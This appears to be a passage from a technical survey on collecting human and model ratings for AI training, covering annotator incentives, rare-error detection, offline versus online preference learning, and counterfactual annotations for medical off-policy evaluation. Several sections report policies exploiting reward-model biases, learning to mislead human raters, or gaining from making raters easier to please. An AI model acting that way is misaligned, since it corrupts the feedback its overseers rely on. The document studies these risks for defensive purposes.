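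A small chance that a rating will have an effect may be enough to make annotators answer honestly but not to make them put in effort. Once an annotator has decided which reply is better, reporting it truthfully takes no more work than lying, but finding out which is better does take work. Suppose checking a claim takes two minutes, which is worth 50 cents to the annotator, and the rating has a one in 10,000 chance of changing how the model behaves. On a strict calculation, the check is worthwhile only if the annotator values the change at more than $5,000. Carson and colleagues found no sign that answers became noisier as the chance of having an effect shrank, as long as it stayed above zero. However, their voters faced a very simple choice. They warn that the result may not hold for surveys that leave people to fill in many missing details, and comparing two long answers is more like such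 a survey.

People don't always act only for their own gain. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) had people play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects. If the offer is rejected, neither gets anything. In the first experiment, 110 people knew that their responses would train an AI they would meet later, and another 103 played without training one. Those training the AI rejected more offers of $3 or less, giving up money to teach it fairness. In a second experiment, people training the AI did the same even when only strangers would meet it.

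The sacrifice was tiny, because each player received only 5% of the result of one round chosen at random from 24. Rejecting $2 therefore cost less than half a cent on average. Still, it shows that people can care about what an AI learns from them even when they gain nothing from it. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) confirmed the effect over five experiments and found that it persisted when the same people played again, knowing they were no longer training an AI.

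People act less responsibly when many others share the responsibility. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*, asked people to make 30 choices about dividing money between themselves and a partner. An algorithm learned from these choices and made a 31st, which was worth as much as half of each person's total earnings. People whose choices alone trained the algorithm chose more generously than people whose choices were mixed with those of 99 others. Sharing the training with one other person also made people more selfish.

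People with less influence over the 31st choice also had less to gain from it, which could be the simplest explanation for why they took more money right away. To test this, the researchers had some people train an algorithm that would divide money only between two strangers. These people gained nothing from the 31st choice but were solely responsible for it, and they were about as generous as those who trained an algorithm for themselves. The feeling of responsibility therefore seems to have made the difference. Klockmann and colleagues reach the same conclusion in the version they published in 2025.

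These tests directly examine how people behave when they train an AI, but the participants divided money rather than rating an AI's answers. No published experiment appears to have asked raters to judge the same AI actions both when told the actions would be discarded and when told they were about to be carried out. The results suggest that telling annotators how their ratings will be used could help, and that telling them they are one of thousands could undo some of the benefit.

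Making people feel responsible has a drawback, however. The players in the ultimatum game stopped behaving as they normally would and showed the AI how they thought people should behave. That may be an improvement for a developer who wants to know what people approve of, but it distorts the results for one who wants to know which restaurant a user would enjoy. Zawojska and Krawczyk mention a similar worry that survey respondents who believe their answers will raise everyone's taxes may report what they think is fair to others rather than what they want themselves.

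### Effort and attention

Caring about the outcome doesn't guarantee careful thought. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), Treiman and colleagues had people train an AI to respond to offers. People tended to reject unfair offers, even though accepting them would have earned more immediately and later. The researchers take this as a sign that people relied more on intuition than deliberation.

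Pay has a clearer effect on effort. *Real incentives really matter* (2026) compares people who earned money for their work with people who were told only to imagine earning it. Imaginary pay produced slightly more effort than no mention of pay, but far less than real pay, even when the imaginary sums were enormous. Raising the fixed payment also increased effort, but cost much more than paying for results.

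Annotators are paid even when the reply is going to be discarded, so this experiment doesn't show that discarding replies makes them lazy. It suggests that annotators work less carefully when careful and careless work pay the same. Wen and colleagues paid their evaluators more for correct decisions, and those evaluators worked hard on answers that nobody was going to use.

Paying for accuracy requires a correct answer to check against. Zawojska and Krawczyk describe a possible substitute, called choice-matching, for questions that have no correct answer, such as how tactful an email is. Each person answers the question of interest and then a second question, such as how others will answer the first. They are paid partly for how well they do on the second question and partly for how well people who gave the same first answer do on it. If people with the same opinion tend to make similar predictions,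 each person does best by reporting their opinion honestly, because that groups them with people who share it.

Zawojska and Krawczyk tried a version of this, called choice-matching, in a survey about solar panels in Warsaw. People said they would pay more under choice-matching than in an ordinary survey, which is surprising if ordinary surveys already exaggerate what people would pay. Nobody knew what the residents would really have paid, so the higher answers could have been more honest or less honest. Choice-matching also rewards people for reporting their opinions honestly, not for putting effort into forming good ones.

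Careless ratings do more harm when they share a bias than when they are random. Suppose attentive annotators prefer the better of two replies 60% of the time. If 30% of annotators choose at random, the better reply still wins 57% of comparisons. The developer would need about twice as many comparisons to measure the preference equally well, but training would still push in the right direction. If that 30% instead always pick the longer reply, and the longer reply is worse, the better reply wins only 42% of the time, and more data would make the developer more confident of the wrong answer.

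Some annotators save effort by asking a language model. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33–46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used one when asked to summarise research abstracts. That share may have changed since 2023, and raters may be less tempted, because choosing the better of two replies is much quicker than writing a summary. When annotators do use a model, the developer gets its judgement instead of the human judgement they paid for. If that model is closely related to the one being trained, the trained model may learn to give answers that a model much like itself prefers.

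### Looking for rare mistakes

Even a conscientious rater may miss a problem that rarely occurs. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search cluttered pictures for a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. The pictures were no harder to search, but people who rarely found a target became quicker to decide that there wasn't one.

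Seriously harmful cases may be much rarer for people who rate AI actions. If one action in a thousand is seriously harmful, someone who reviews 500 a day will see a harmful one every two days on average. Consulting people rarely, as in Christiano's proposal, would give them more time for each decision but would not increase the share of harmful decisions they see.

Airports have the same difficulty with weapons in luggage. Many use software called threat image projection, which inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into X-ray images of real bags. Screeners who flag the bag learn that the threat was fictional, and those who let it through learn that they missed one. Screeners therefore see threats more often than passengers bring them, and their employer learns who is missing them. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues later found support for this idea in the laboratory, where short bursts of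 practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people find rare targets afterwards.

A developer could plant harmful actions among the ones that raters review. Ten planted actions a day would raise the share of harmful ones from 0.1% to about 2%. Raters would probably flag more harmless actions too, because making targets more common mainly makes people more willing to report one. The planted actions would also have to resemble the real problems. If they were all obvious, such as an assistant deleting a whole inbox, raters might learn to look for obvious mistakes and miss subtler ones, such as a program that fails in one unusual case.

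Baggage screeners have a reason to be careful that many annotators lack, because any bag might contain a real bomb. They give a fictional gun the same attention as a real one only while they can't tell the two apart. An annotator who knows that every reply will be discarded won't mistake a planted reply for one that will be used, and so lacks the screeners' reason to be careful.

One way to give ratings consequences would be to have people rate replies first, then send a random fraction of those they approve. The ticket-stub vote suggests that a 20% chance of being sent might make people answer much as they would if every approved reply went out. As with any rating given before execution, sending a reply couldn't change that reply's rating but could still affect later ones. The developer would get more attention from raters but lose some of the protection that discarding every reply had provided.

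## What can a fixed set of past ratings not cover?

Careful ratings are expensive, so developers often reuse old ones. In offline preference learning, raters compare pairs of answers once, and the developer trains a policy on only those stored comparisons. The answers may come from an earlier version of the policy or from other models. A new policy cannot change comparisons that people made before it existed, which gives the developer strong protection against influence. But training also leads the policy to write answers unlike any in the dataset, and the old ratings may be a poor guide to those.

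### Learning directly from comparisons

Each stored comparison consists of a prompt x, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l. Under the Bradley-Terry model, which RLHF uses to train its reward models, a rater prefers y_w with probability σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. RLHF normally penalises a policy π for drifting away from a reference model π_ref, which is usually the model before this stage of training. Under that penalty, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales the results. The reward of an answer therefore equals β log(π/π_ref), plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels in any comparison. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts this implicit reward into the Bradley-Terry formula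 and adjusts the policy to minimise

−log σ(β log[π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)]).

A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model, the reverse of its role in the earlier sycophancy calculation.

Suppose a tenant asks for an email to a landlord. The reference model writes reply A 10% of the time and reply B 10% of the time, and a rater preferred A. Before training, both implicit rewards are zero, so the formula predicts a 50% preference for A and the loss is 0.69. If training raises A to 20% and lowers B to 5%, A becomes four times as likely as B. With β = 0.5, the reward gap is then 0.5 × ln 4 = 0.69, the predicted preference for A is 67%, and the loss falls to 0.41. With β = 0.1, A would have to become 1,024 times as likely as B for the predicted preference to reach 67%.

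Rafailov and colleagues expected developers to reuse public datasets instead of collecting new comparisons. When the model that wrote a dataset's answers wasn't available, they first trained the reference model to imitate the preferred answers, which made its answers more like those in the dataset.

### What a new policy cannot influence

Decoupled approval protects ratings only if tampering raises them all equally. Old comparisons don't depend on that assumption. If the developer keeps them where the policy can't edit them, no action the policy takes can raise its own rating or any other. The fixed dataset that Bengio and colleagues propose for their predictor has the same advantage.

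The policy can still pick up the raters' mistakes, and earlier models may have influenced the raters. For example, the users who gave Meta's chatbot hearts had already spent time talking to it. If those conversations influenced their reactions, the dataset preserves that influence, and a policy trained on the data may copy whatever caused it.

The rater may be a model. According to *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026), a model judge can pass on some of its biases through its choices, though the effect is weaker when the judge compares answers in the ordinary way.

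### Probability that moves to unrated answers

The DPO loss depends only on the two answers in each comparison. In the landlord example, the policy could also reach a loss of 0.41 by lowering the probability of A to 4% and of B to 1%. A would again be four times as likely as B, but the total probability of all other replies would have risen from 80% to 95%. The comparison gives no information about whether those replies are good.

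Something similar happens in practice. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained policies with a loss closely related to DPO and tracked the probability of the preferred answers in their datasets (*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*). That probability fell during training, most sharply in the offline experiments. The policies learned to make the preferred answers unlikely and the rejected ones even less likely. They still improved overall, so not all of the lost probability went to bad answers, but the improvement came indirectly.

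An implicit reward can also fail on answers that mean the same as the rated ones. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained implicit and explicit reward models on the same comparisons. The implicit models ranked paraphrased or translated answers less accurately because they depended more on the exact words. For example, raising the reward of "I can't pay until Friday" might not change the reward of "Friday is the earliest I can pay", or might even lower it. But when the subject changed to mathematics or programming, the implicit models did as well as the explicit ones or better.

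Researchers describe the general problem in terms of coverage. If the model that wrote a dataset gives a certain kind of reply once in 1,000 attempts, and the ideal policy would give it half the time, the ratio between the two probabilities is 500. A thousand stored replies would contain about one example. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) defines a coverage number C that is never larger than the largest such ratio. C can be much smaller, because replies with similar features provide evidence about one another.

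A learner restricted to comparisons of the starting policy's answers provably needs, in the worst case, about C/ε² comparisons to bring its error down to ε. If raters instead compare answers from each updated policy, the total is about C × ln(1/ε). Ignoring constant factors, if C = 500, reaching an error of 0.1 would require 50,000 comparisons with the first method and 1,150 with the second. For an error of 0.01, the figures are five million and 2,300. The second method needs far fewer because each update brings the policy closer to the ideal one, which makes its next answers more informative to rate.

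The proof assumes that the policies come from a simple family and that raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. The second assumption excludes raters whom the policy could mislead, so the theory shows the advantage of fresh ratings without accounting for that risk.

### A Pong player that did not score

Researchers ran into the coverage problem early in RLHF research. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People compared clips one or two seconds long, and their comparisons trained a reward model whose predictions the agents learned from. People were given new clips to compare throughout training.

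In one test, Christiano and colleagues used only comparisons from the beginning of training, with a program in place of the human raters. The agents did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so they played extremely long rallies that repeated the same movements. A beginner at Pong mostly misses the ball, so the early clips presumably showed far more about losing points than winning them. The researchers concluded that people need to give feedback during training, not just before it.

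These agents produced new behaviour as they trained, but the reward model stayed the same and no longer described the game well once the agents had improved.

### Fresh answers or fresh ratings?

Later comparisons of "offline" and "online" training differ in what they test. A developer can train on old answers with old ratings, as in ordinary DPO. The developer can also have the current policy write new answers, then either score them with a reward model trained on old ratings or ask people to rate them. The current policy can influence a person only when people rate its answers, so it matters here whether the improvement from online training comes from the new answers or from the new human ratings.

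Tang and colleagues tested whether training on new answers helps when no new ratings are collected. Using four public datasets, they simulated the raters with a large preference model. The offline policies learned directly from the simulated ratings, while the online policies wrote new answers and a smaller preference model trained on the same ratings judged them. Online training produced better policies at the same distance from the starting model, and its best results beat the best offline results on all four datasets.

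To test whether poor coverage explained the gap between online and offline training, the researchers saved every answer from an online run, shuffled them and trained an offline policy on the result. The offline policy now had the same coverage, but it hardly improved on most of the datasets. The order mattered because online training always uses answers that the policy is currently likely to write. Coverage explained more of the gap when the researchers changed the loss so that the policy simply learned to imitate the preferred answers. On two of three tasks, it also explained more as the policies grew larger.

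In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often the answers came from an updated policy. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO separately on mathematics and on ordinary chat requests. A program checked the mathematics answers, and a fixed reward model scored the chat answers. GPT-4o judged the models' answers on the two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

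| When the policy that writes the answers is updated | Math500, correct | AlpacaEval, win rate | Arena-Hard, score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4% | 32.0% | 27.8 |
| Never (offline) | 53.7% | 39.4% | 38.2 |
| Every 100 steps | 58.9% | Unstable | Unstable |
| Every 10 steps | 57.2% | 61.1% | 43.0 |
| Every 5 steps | Not reported | 58.5% | 49.8 |
| Every step (online) | 58.7% | 62.8% | 50.4 |

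Occasional updates gave most of the benefit of constant ones, except on Arena-Hard when updates came every ten steps. Even that gap nearly disappeared when an older version of GPT-4 did the judging. The policies gained a great deal from fresh answers, even though no human rated any answers during these runs.

A fixed reward model also has weaknesses. Tang and colleagues found that their preference model became less accurate as the policy's answers diverged from those the preference model was trained on. In the chat experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, answers grew longer because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores, and the researchers had to correct for length when choosing which version of the policy to keep. Fresh answers also cover only the kinds of prompt the developer includes. Online training on chat requests alone cut the model's score on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%.

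*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) tests what fresh ratings add. In every condition, the policy wrote new answers. In the offline condition, a reward model learned from up to 200,000 comparisons of the starting model's answers and then stayed fixed. In the online conditions, a simulated rater compared the current policy's answers in batches of 64, and both the reward model and the policy were updated after each batch. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the best online method matched offline training with 200,000.

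That method also selected which answers to compare. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 answers, and the rater saw the pair whose comparison was hardest for the reward model to predict. The tenfold saving therefore reflects both fresh ratings and better-chosen pairs, although online training without this selection also beat offline training. The researchers extrapolate that a million comparisons chosen this way would be as useful as a billion offline ones, but they have not tested that.

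### When old data works as well or better

A model learns little from fresh answers if it can't yet write good ones. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models with DPO, using either answers from an existing dataset or the models' own answers. The same preference model rated both sets. Llama-3 gained 9.5 percentage points on AlpacaEval from its own answers and 3.1 from the existing ones. Zephyr, which started out weaker, gained 5.6 points from its own answers and 12.7 from the existing ones. Phi-2, the weakest, got slightly worse when trained on its own answers.

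Zephyr did best when it trained first on the existing answers and then on its own, which raised its win rate from 8.1% to 33.3%. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model first needs varied examples to learn what raters prefer, and benefits from its own answers once those are good enough. A developer could follow this order and delay contact between the policy and its raters until the second stage.

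Scoring new answers during training can also make it easier for a model to exploit flaws in the reward model. In *CroCo* (2026), which trains models to work better across languages, offline DPO improved on the starting model and kept the improvement, while online DPO with the same reward model stayed close to the starting model's performance. The paper attributes this to the online policy exploiting the reward model's biases. Offline training uses the reward model only once, to score answers written beforehand, so the policy can't keep finding new errors to exploit.

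Stored data can work well for physical tasks too, if it contains the right pieces of behaviour. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, replayed pairs of clips of recorded behaviour and asked which clip was better. A reward model trained on the answers then scored all the recordings, and those scores were used as rewards to train a new policy. The robot took no new actions at any stage, which makes the method attractive where trial and error would be dangerous.

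The number of comparisons the method needed depended on the task. In a simple maze, 15 comparisons were enough to perform nearly as well as a policy trained on the true rewards for a million recorded steps. Fifteen were too few in a larger maze, and even with 150, a simulated running robot still fell short. A program made these comparisons using the true rewards. In a small pilot study, six people taught an agent to reach a goal in the larger maze, and the best version of the method scored 122.6, compared with 134.6 for training on the true rewards.

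Many popular benchmarks could not have measured any of this. When Shin and colleagues replaced every reward in the data with zero, the policies often did about as well as before. On one set of recordings of the running robot, the score fell only from 4,096 to 3,898. The training algorithm was largely imitating the recordings, so we can learn little about the ratings from a high score on such tasks. But in the larger maze, setting the rewards to zero cut the score from 134.6 to 34.5, because the recordings showed an agent travelling to many places and only the rewards indicated which one mattered.

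In an open maze, the method taught an agent to circle anticlockwise by joining short stretches of recorded travel, although no recording contained a full circle. A few ratings were enough because the recordings already covered the necessary movements. If no recording had entered one corner of the maze, more ratings of the existing clips would not have shown what happened there.

Situations missing from the ratings are a more serious problem for language models that act over many steps. An assistant that misreads a calendar may then have to deal with a double booking that no earlier model caused. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) notes that a fixed set of comparisons can miss such failures, which arise only from the trained model's own earlier steps.

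### Collecting ratings in batches

When a policy behaves in ways the old ratings don't cover, somebody has to rate the new behaviour. The policy can then influence its raters again through the answers they read, even if nobody else receives those answers.

A compromise is to collect ratings in batches. The developer freezes the policy, has people rate a large set of its answers, and trains on those ratings before starting the next batch. Asghari and colleagues included this method in their comparison, using 25,600 ratings per batch. It updated the policy about eight times in 200,000 ratings, whereas their fully online method updated it more than 3,000 times. They report that smaller batches bring larger gains but require more computing, since each batch means training a new reward model and a new policy.

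In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied four such rounds with a small language model and a simulated rater. They checked each round for overoptimisation, where the reward model's scores for a policy keep rising while the rater's real opinion of it stops improving or falls. Overoptimisation shrank with each round as the reward models became more accurate, but some remained after the fourth. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. Kim and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, two rounds can be enough if the developer carefully selects which answers to compare.

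A few large batches could therefore restore much of the coverage while leaving the developer time to check the ratings before training on them. For example, a second group of raters with more time or better evidence could judge a sample from each batch, and the developer could discard any batch on which the two groups disagreed too often.

Collecting ratings in batches helps less with persuasion. If a misleading style wins comparisons in the first batch, the policy trained on those ratings will use it more when writing the second. Wen and colleagues found that even a single round of training on human verdicts can teach a model to mislead people.

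How the developer combines the rounds also matters. Wolf and colleagues got their best results by pooling the comparisons from every round. They also found it safest to restart each policy from the original model, because policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early mistakes. Restarting would also remove any manipulative habits a policy had picked up, but if those habits had earned good ratings, the next policy could learn them again from the pooled comparisons.

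Rewarding a policy for its results over several rounds would be riskier. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) describes learners that could do better by changing the people or data they will meet later, but don't do so until the training method changes. Suppose a developer runs ten policies in parallel, each with its own raters, and keeps the ones whose ratings rise most over a year. A policy that had made its raters easier to please would be more likely to be kept, even if each round of training used only that round's ratings.

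The experiments with batches can't show how large this danger is, because their simulated raters never change. With human raters, a developer could repeat some comparisons from the first batch in every later batch. If the raters began to judge the same pairs differently, their standards would have changed, perhaps because of the policy's answers, practice or fatigue. New raters who had never read the policy's work could help to tell these causes apart.

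## Do expert judgements of untaken actions improve estimates from logs?

Like a fixed set of ratings, a hospital's records are incomplete. They show how patients did on the doses they received, but not how they would have done on other doses. A hospital that wants to assess a new dosing rule without trying it on anyone can ask experts to judge those missing outcomes. In tests where simulated experts or language models supplied the judgements, adding them often made the estimates much more accurate, but adding them carelessly made the estimates worse. No published study appears to have tried the method with judgements from clinicians.

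### Three ways to reuse old records

Off-policy evaluation uses a log of one policy's decisions to estimate how well another policy would have done. Suppose a hospital has records of 100 similar patients who needed potassium. Doctors gave 90 of them 20 milliequivalents (mEq, a unit of dose) and the other ten 40 mEq. The reward is 1 if a patient's potassium is in the normal range two hours later and 0 otherwise. The smaller dose worked for 63 of the 90 patients (70%) and the larger dose for eight of the ten (80%). A proposed rule would give each dose half the time. The doctors' habits are the behaviour policy, π_b, and the proposed rule is the target policy, π_e.

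Importance sampling gives a record more weight if the new rule would choose that dose more often than the doctors did:

V_IS = (1/N) Σ [π_e(a_i | s_i)/π_b(a_i | s_i)] r_i,

where s_i is the condition of patient i, a_i is the dose and r_i is the reward. Patients on 20 mEq get a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and patients on 40 mEq get 0.5/0.1 = 5. The estimate is (0.56 × 63 + 5 × 8)/100, or about 0.75, which is what a rule that splits patients evenly between a 70% dose and an 80% dose should achieve.

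The estimate depends heavily on ten people, each of whom gets nine times the weight of anyone else. If the larger dose had worked for seven of them instead of eight, the estimate would have dropped to 0.70. If the doctors had never given 40 mEq, the formula would have returned 0.35, as though the larger dose always failed.

When bad outcomes carry negative rewards, missing records can make a terrible policy look good. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning* gives an example from the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Doctors rarely withhold treatment from critically ill patients, so a policy that always withheld it would match almost none of the records of patients who died. Those deaths supply most of the negative rewards, so without them the policy would get a misleadingly high score.

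The direct method avoids large weights by training a reward model, R̂, on the records. This reward model predicts outcomes, whereas the one in RLHF predicts ratings. The estimate is the average prediction for the doses the new rule would give:

V_DM = Σ_s d₀(s) Σ_a π_e(a | s) R̂(s, a),

where d₀(s) is the share of patients in condition s. This is steadier than importance sampling, but any mistake in the reward model goes straight into the estimate. If the model predicted 70% success on 20 mEq and only 60% on 40 mEq, the hospital would get 0.65.

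A doubly robust estimator starts from the direct method and uses the recorded outcomes to correct it:

V_DR = (1/N) Σ {R̂(s_i, π_e) + [π_e(a_i | s_i)/π_b(a_i | s_i)] (r_i − R̂(s_i, a_i))}.

Here R̂(s_i, π_e) is the prediction for patient i, averaged over the doses the new rule might choose. The faulty model predicted six successes among the ten patients on 40 mEq, but there were eight. Each of the two extra successes has a weight of 5, so together they add 10/100 to the estimate and bring it from 0.65 back to 0.75. The large weights now multiply only the model's errors, so a good model makes the estimate steadier. But the correction works only if some patients received the dose.

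### Asking what another dose would have done

In *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*, Tang and Wiens (2023) suggest asking clinicians about the missing cases. A clinician looks at the record of a patient who received 20 mEq and predicts what would have happened with 40 mEq. This prediction is called a counterfactual annotation.

Adding an annotation to the log as though it were another patient can make the estimate wrong, even if the annotation is correct. Tang and Wiens show this with a small example, restated here in medical terms. Suppose that mild and severe cases are equally common, and that mild cases always recover (a reward of 1) and severe cases never do (0), whatever the treatment. Every policy therefore has a true value of 0.5. The log contains one mild and one severe case, both given treatment A. A clinician adds, correctly, that the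 mild case would also have recovered on treatment B.

The hospital wants to evaluate a policy that gives B to mild cases and A to severe ones. The log now seems to contain three patients, and half of the mild ones received B, so importance sampling gives

(1/3) [(0/0.5) × 1 + (1/0.5) × 1 + (1/1) × 0] = 2/3.

The estimate is too high because the extra record makes mild cases look twice as common as severe ones.

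Tang and Wiens repair this by making the real record and its annotation share the weight of one patient. The record gets a weight of α and the annotation gets 1 − α, and these also become the apparent probabilities of treatments A and B for mild cases. The mild patient then contributes

α × (0/α) × 1 + (1 − α) × [1/(1 − α)] × 1 = 1,

and the severe patient contributes 0. The average over two patients is 0.5, as it should be, for any α between 0 and 1.

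The formula becomes very simple if clinicians annotate every untaken action and all the weights are equal. Each patient then contributes

π_e(a | s) r + Σ π_e(ã | s) g(ã),

where g(ã) is the annotation for an untaken action ã. This is the average of the real outcome and the predicted ones, weighted by how often the new policy would choose each action. No small probability appears in a denominator, so no handful of patients can dominate the result.

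Tang and Wiens tested the method on simulated sepsis patients, in 50 sets of 1,000. Treatment took several steps, so an annotation had to predict the total reward for the rest of a patient's stay. Rewards ranged from −1 to 1. The first column of figures below is the root mean squared error, which measures the typical size of a mistake. The second is how often the estimates correctly indicated whether a new policy was better than the old one.

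| Estimator | Typical error | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| No annotations | 0.113 | 76.5% |
| Perfect annotations, added as new patients | 0.128 | 50.0% |
| Perfect annotations, sharing weight | 0.013 | 95.7% |
| Annotations that assume usual care afterwards | 0.070 | 86.8% |
| The same annotations after a correction | 0.028 | 90.1% |

To annotate perfectly, clinicians would have to predict what would happen if the patient received the untaken treatment and the new policy then made every later decision. They could hardly do that for an unfamiliar policy, and would more likely assume that their colleagues' usual care followed, as in the last two rows. The correction uses a rough model of the disease, built from the log, to estimate how much difference the later decisions make.

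The estimates remained good even when the annotations had random errors with a standard deviation of 1, which is half the width of the reward scale.

The number of annotations is a bigger obstacle. With eight possible treatments, 1,000 patients and ten decisions per patient, annotating every untaken action would take 70,000 predictions. Tang and Wiens suggest collecting some of these annotations and training a model to fill in the rest, which worked well in the simulator.

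### Where wrong annotations do least harm

Random mistakes average out, but clinicians may all overestimate the same unfamiliar treatment. Suppose the hospital's annotators expect 40 mEq to work 95% of the time, when the true figure is 80%. Ninety of the 100 patients did not receive that dose, so with equal weights the estimate uses the annotation instead of a real outcome for those 90. The estimate for the new rule then averages about 0.82 instead of 0.75.

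Mandyam, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *CANDOR*, studied how to use annotations that might be wrong. A doubly robust estimator combines a reward model with a correction, so they tried adding annotations to the reward model's training data, to the correction, and to both. They proved that when annotations are wrong, the estimate stays unbiased only if they are used solely to train the reward model. Unbiased means correct on average over the many logs that the same doctors might have produced.

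In the potassium example, the optimistic annotations might lead the reward model to predict 95% success on 40 mEq. The direct method would then give (0.70 + 0.95)/2 = 0.825. But the model predicts 9.5 successes among the ten patients who actually received 40 mEq, and there were only eight. Weighting this shortfall of 1.5 by 5 lowers the estimate by 0.075, back to 0.75.

This works for any prediction, however wrong. The correction subtracts R̂(s, a) multiplied by the importance weight, and for patients in condition s the average amount subtracted is

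Σ π_b(a | s) × [π_e(a | s)/π_b(a | s)] × R̂(s, a) = Σ π_e(a | s) R̂(s, a).

The right-hand side equals the term the estimator added in its first part, so the prediction cancels and only real outcomes remain. The other two versions treat annotations as outcomes in the correction, so errors in the annotations do not cancel.

But π_b(a | s) cancels only if it isn't zero. If the doctors had never given 40 mEq, no patient's outcome could show that the annotators were too optimistic, and the estimate would stay at 0.825. The guarantee therefore covers only actions that the doctors sometimes took. Ordinary importance sampling was already unbiased for those actions, so the annotations only make the estimate steadier. The accuracy of any estimate for a dose that nobody has received depends entirely on the annotations or the reward model's extrapolation.

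The proof also assumes that the hospital knows how often its doctors chose each dose and trains the reward model on different records from the ones it uses for the estimate.

Mandyam and colleagues varied the annotations' errors in a simulated exercise programme that sends people prompts to walk more. Shared errors made estimates inaccurate when the annotations were used in the correction, but hardly affected the version that used them only in the reward model. Random errors again had little effect. In another simple simulation, adding perfect annotations as new patients roughly tripled the typical error of a doubly robust estimator, from 0.108 to 0.317. Tang and Wiens' warning about the mix of patients therefore applies to this kind of estimator too.

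### Potassium dosing in real records

The same researchers also used MIMIC-IV, a database of patients at a Boston hospital. Patients with kidney disease usually receive less potassium, because their kidneys have trouble removing the excess. The researchers tried to estimate how well the potassium dosing of kidney patients worked, using only the records of patients without kidney disease. OpenAI's o1 model supplied the annotations by predicting a patient's potassium level after a dose that the patient had not received. A program then checked whether the predicted level was in the normal range.

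With 100 annotations, the version that used them only in the reward model had the smallest error of all the estimators. Importance sampling with annotations had the largest, which suggests that o1's predictions were imperfect. Adding more annotations improved the reward-model version at first, then made no difference. The versions that used annotations in the correction remained inaccurate.

Mandyam and colleagues judged each estimate by comparing it with how the kidney patients actually did. But those patients differed from the others in more than their doses, so part of the measured error may not come from dosing. The researchers also had to infer both dosing policies from the records, so the conditions of their proof did not strictly hold. The method still did well, though on one task with one source of annotations.

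In *APRIL*, Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues (2025) went on to compare five language models and added a second task, treating low sodium. They first asked the models to predict blood levels after doses that patients had actually received. The models scored 0.79 to 0.89 for potassium and 0.74 to 0.81 for sodium at predicting whether a level would be low, normal or high, where 1 is a perfect score. Predictions for untaken doses could be less accurate, because doctors may have avoided a dose for reasons that also affect how the patient would have responded to it.

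The benefit of annotations depended on how much the old and new policies differed. There was little room for improvement when the researchers used women's records to estimate the results of men's treatment, because men and women received nearly the same doses. When they used patients on low doses to estimate the results of high doses, annotations reduced the typical error by up to 83% for potassium and 49% for sodium. The gains levelled off at about 700 annotations for potassium and 500 for sodium. Combining the predictions of two models was no better than using the better one alone.

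Mandyam and colleagues suggest deciding when to stop adding annotations by measuring how evenly the records and annotations together cover the possible doses. They use the entropy −Σ p(a) ln p(a), where p(a) is the share of records and annotations that concern dose a. Entropy is highest when every dose is equally common, and it was close to its maximum when the gains levelled off. It doesn't depend on whether the annotations are right, so a model that predicted a normal potassium level after every dose would score as well as an accurate one.

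*APRIL* used the direct method, so no real outcomes corrected the language models' mistakes. Few patients in the low-dose group had received the doses in question, so there would have been little data for such a correction. The estimates therefore improved most where they depended most on the language models being right. Potassium and sodium are favourable cases, because doctors have treated both for decades and the body's response is fairly predictable.

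A hospital would also want to know how far off an estimate might be. *PERRY* (2025) provides confidence intervals for estimates that combine real and synthetic records. In four settings, one using real health records, the intervals contained the true value as often as they should and were at least as narrow as those from methods without synthetic data.

### How biased can a useful annotator be?

Annotators differ in price as well as accuracy. Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation*, calculate which annotations are worth buying. They use the version of the estimator that confines annotations to the reward model, where an annotator's bias doesn't shift the estimate on average but does make it less steady. For one kind of patient and one dose, a first annotation does no harm if

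ε² ≤ η((n + 1)σ²/n − Δ).

Here ε is the annotator's average error, and η is one minus the probability that the behaviour policy chooses the dose. The number of real outcomes the reward model has for that dose is n, the variance of real outcomes is σ², and Δ is how much the variance of annotations exceeds σ². The formula leaves out interactions between the doses that a patient might receive.

Suppose that doctors choose a dose 10% of the time, so η = 0.9, and that the reward model has four real outcomes for it. If σ² = 1 and Δ = 0.25, the right-hand side is 0.9 × (1.25 − 0.25) = 0.9, and the annotator's bias can be as large as about 0.95. With only four patients to rely on, an annotation can therefore help even when its bias is nearly a full standard deviation of the outcomes.

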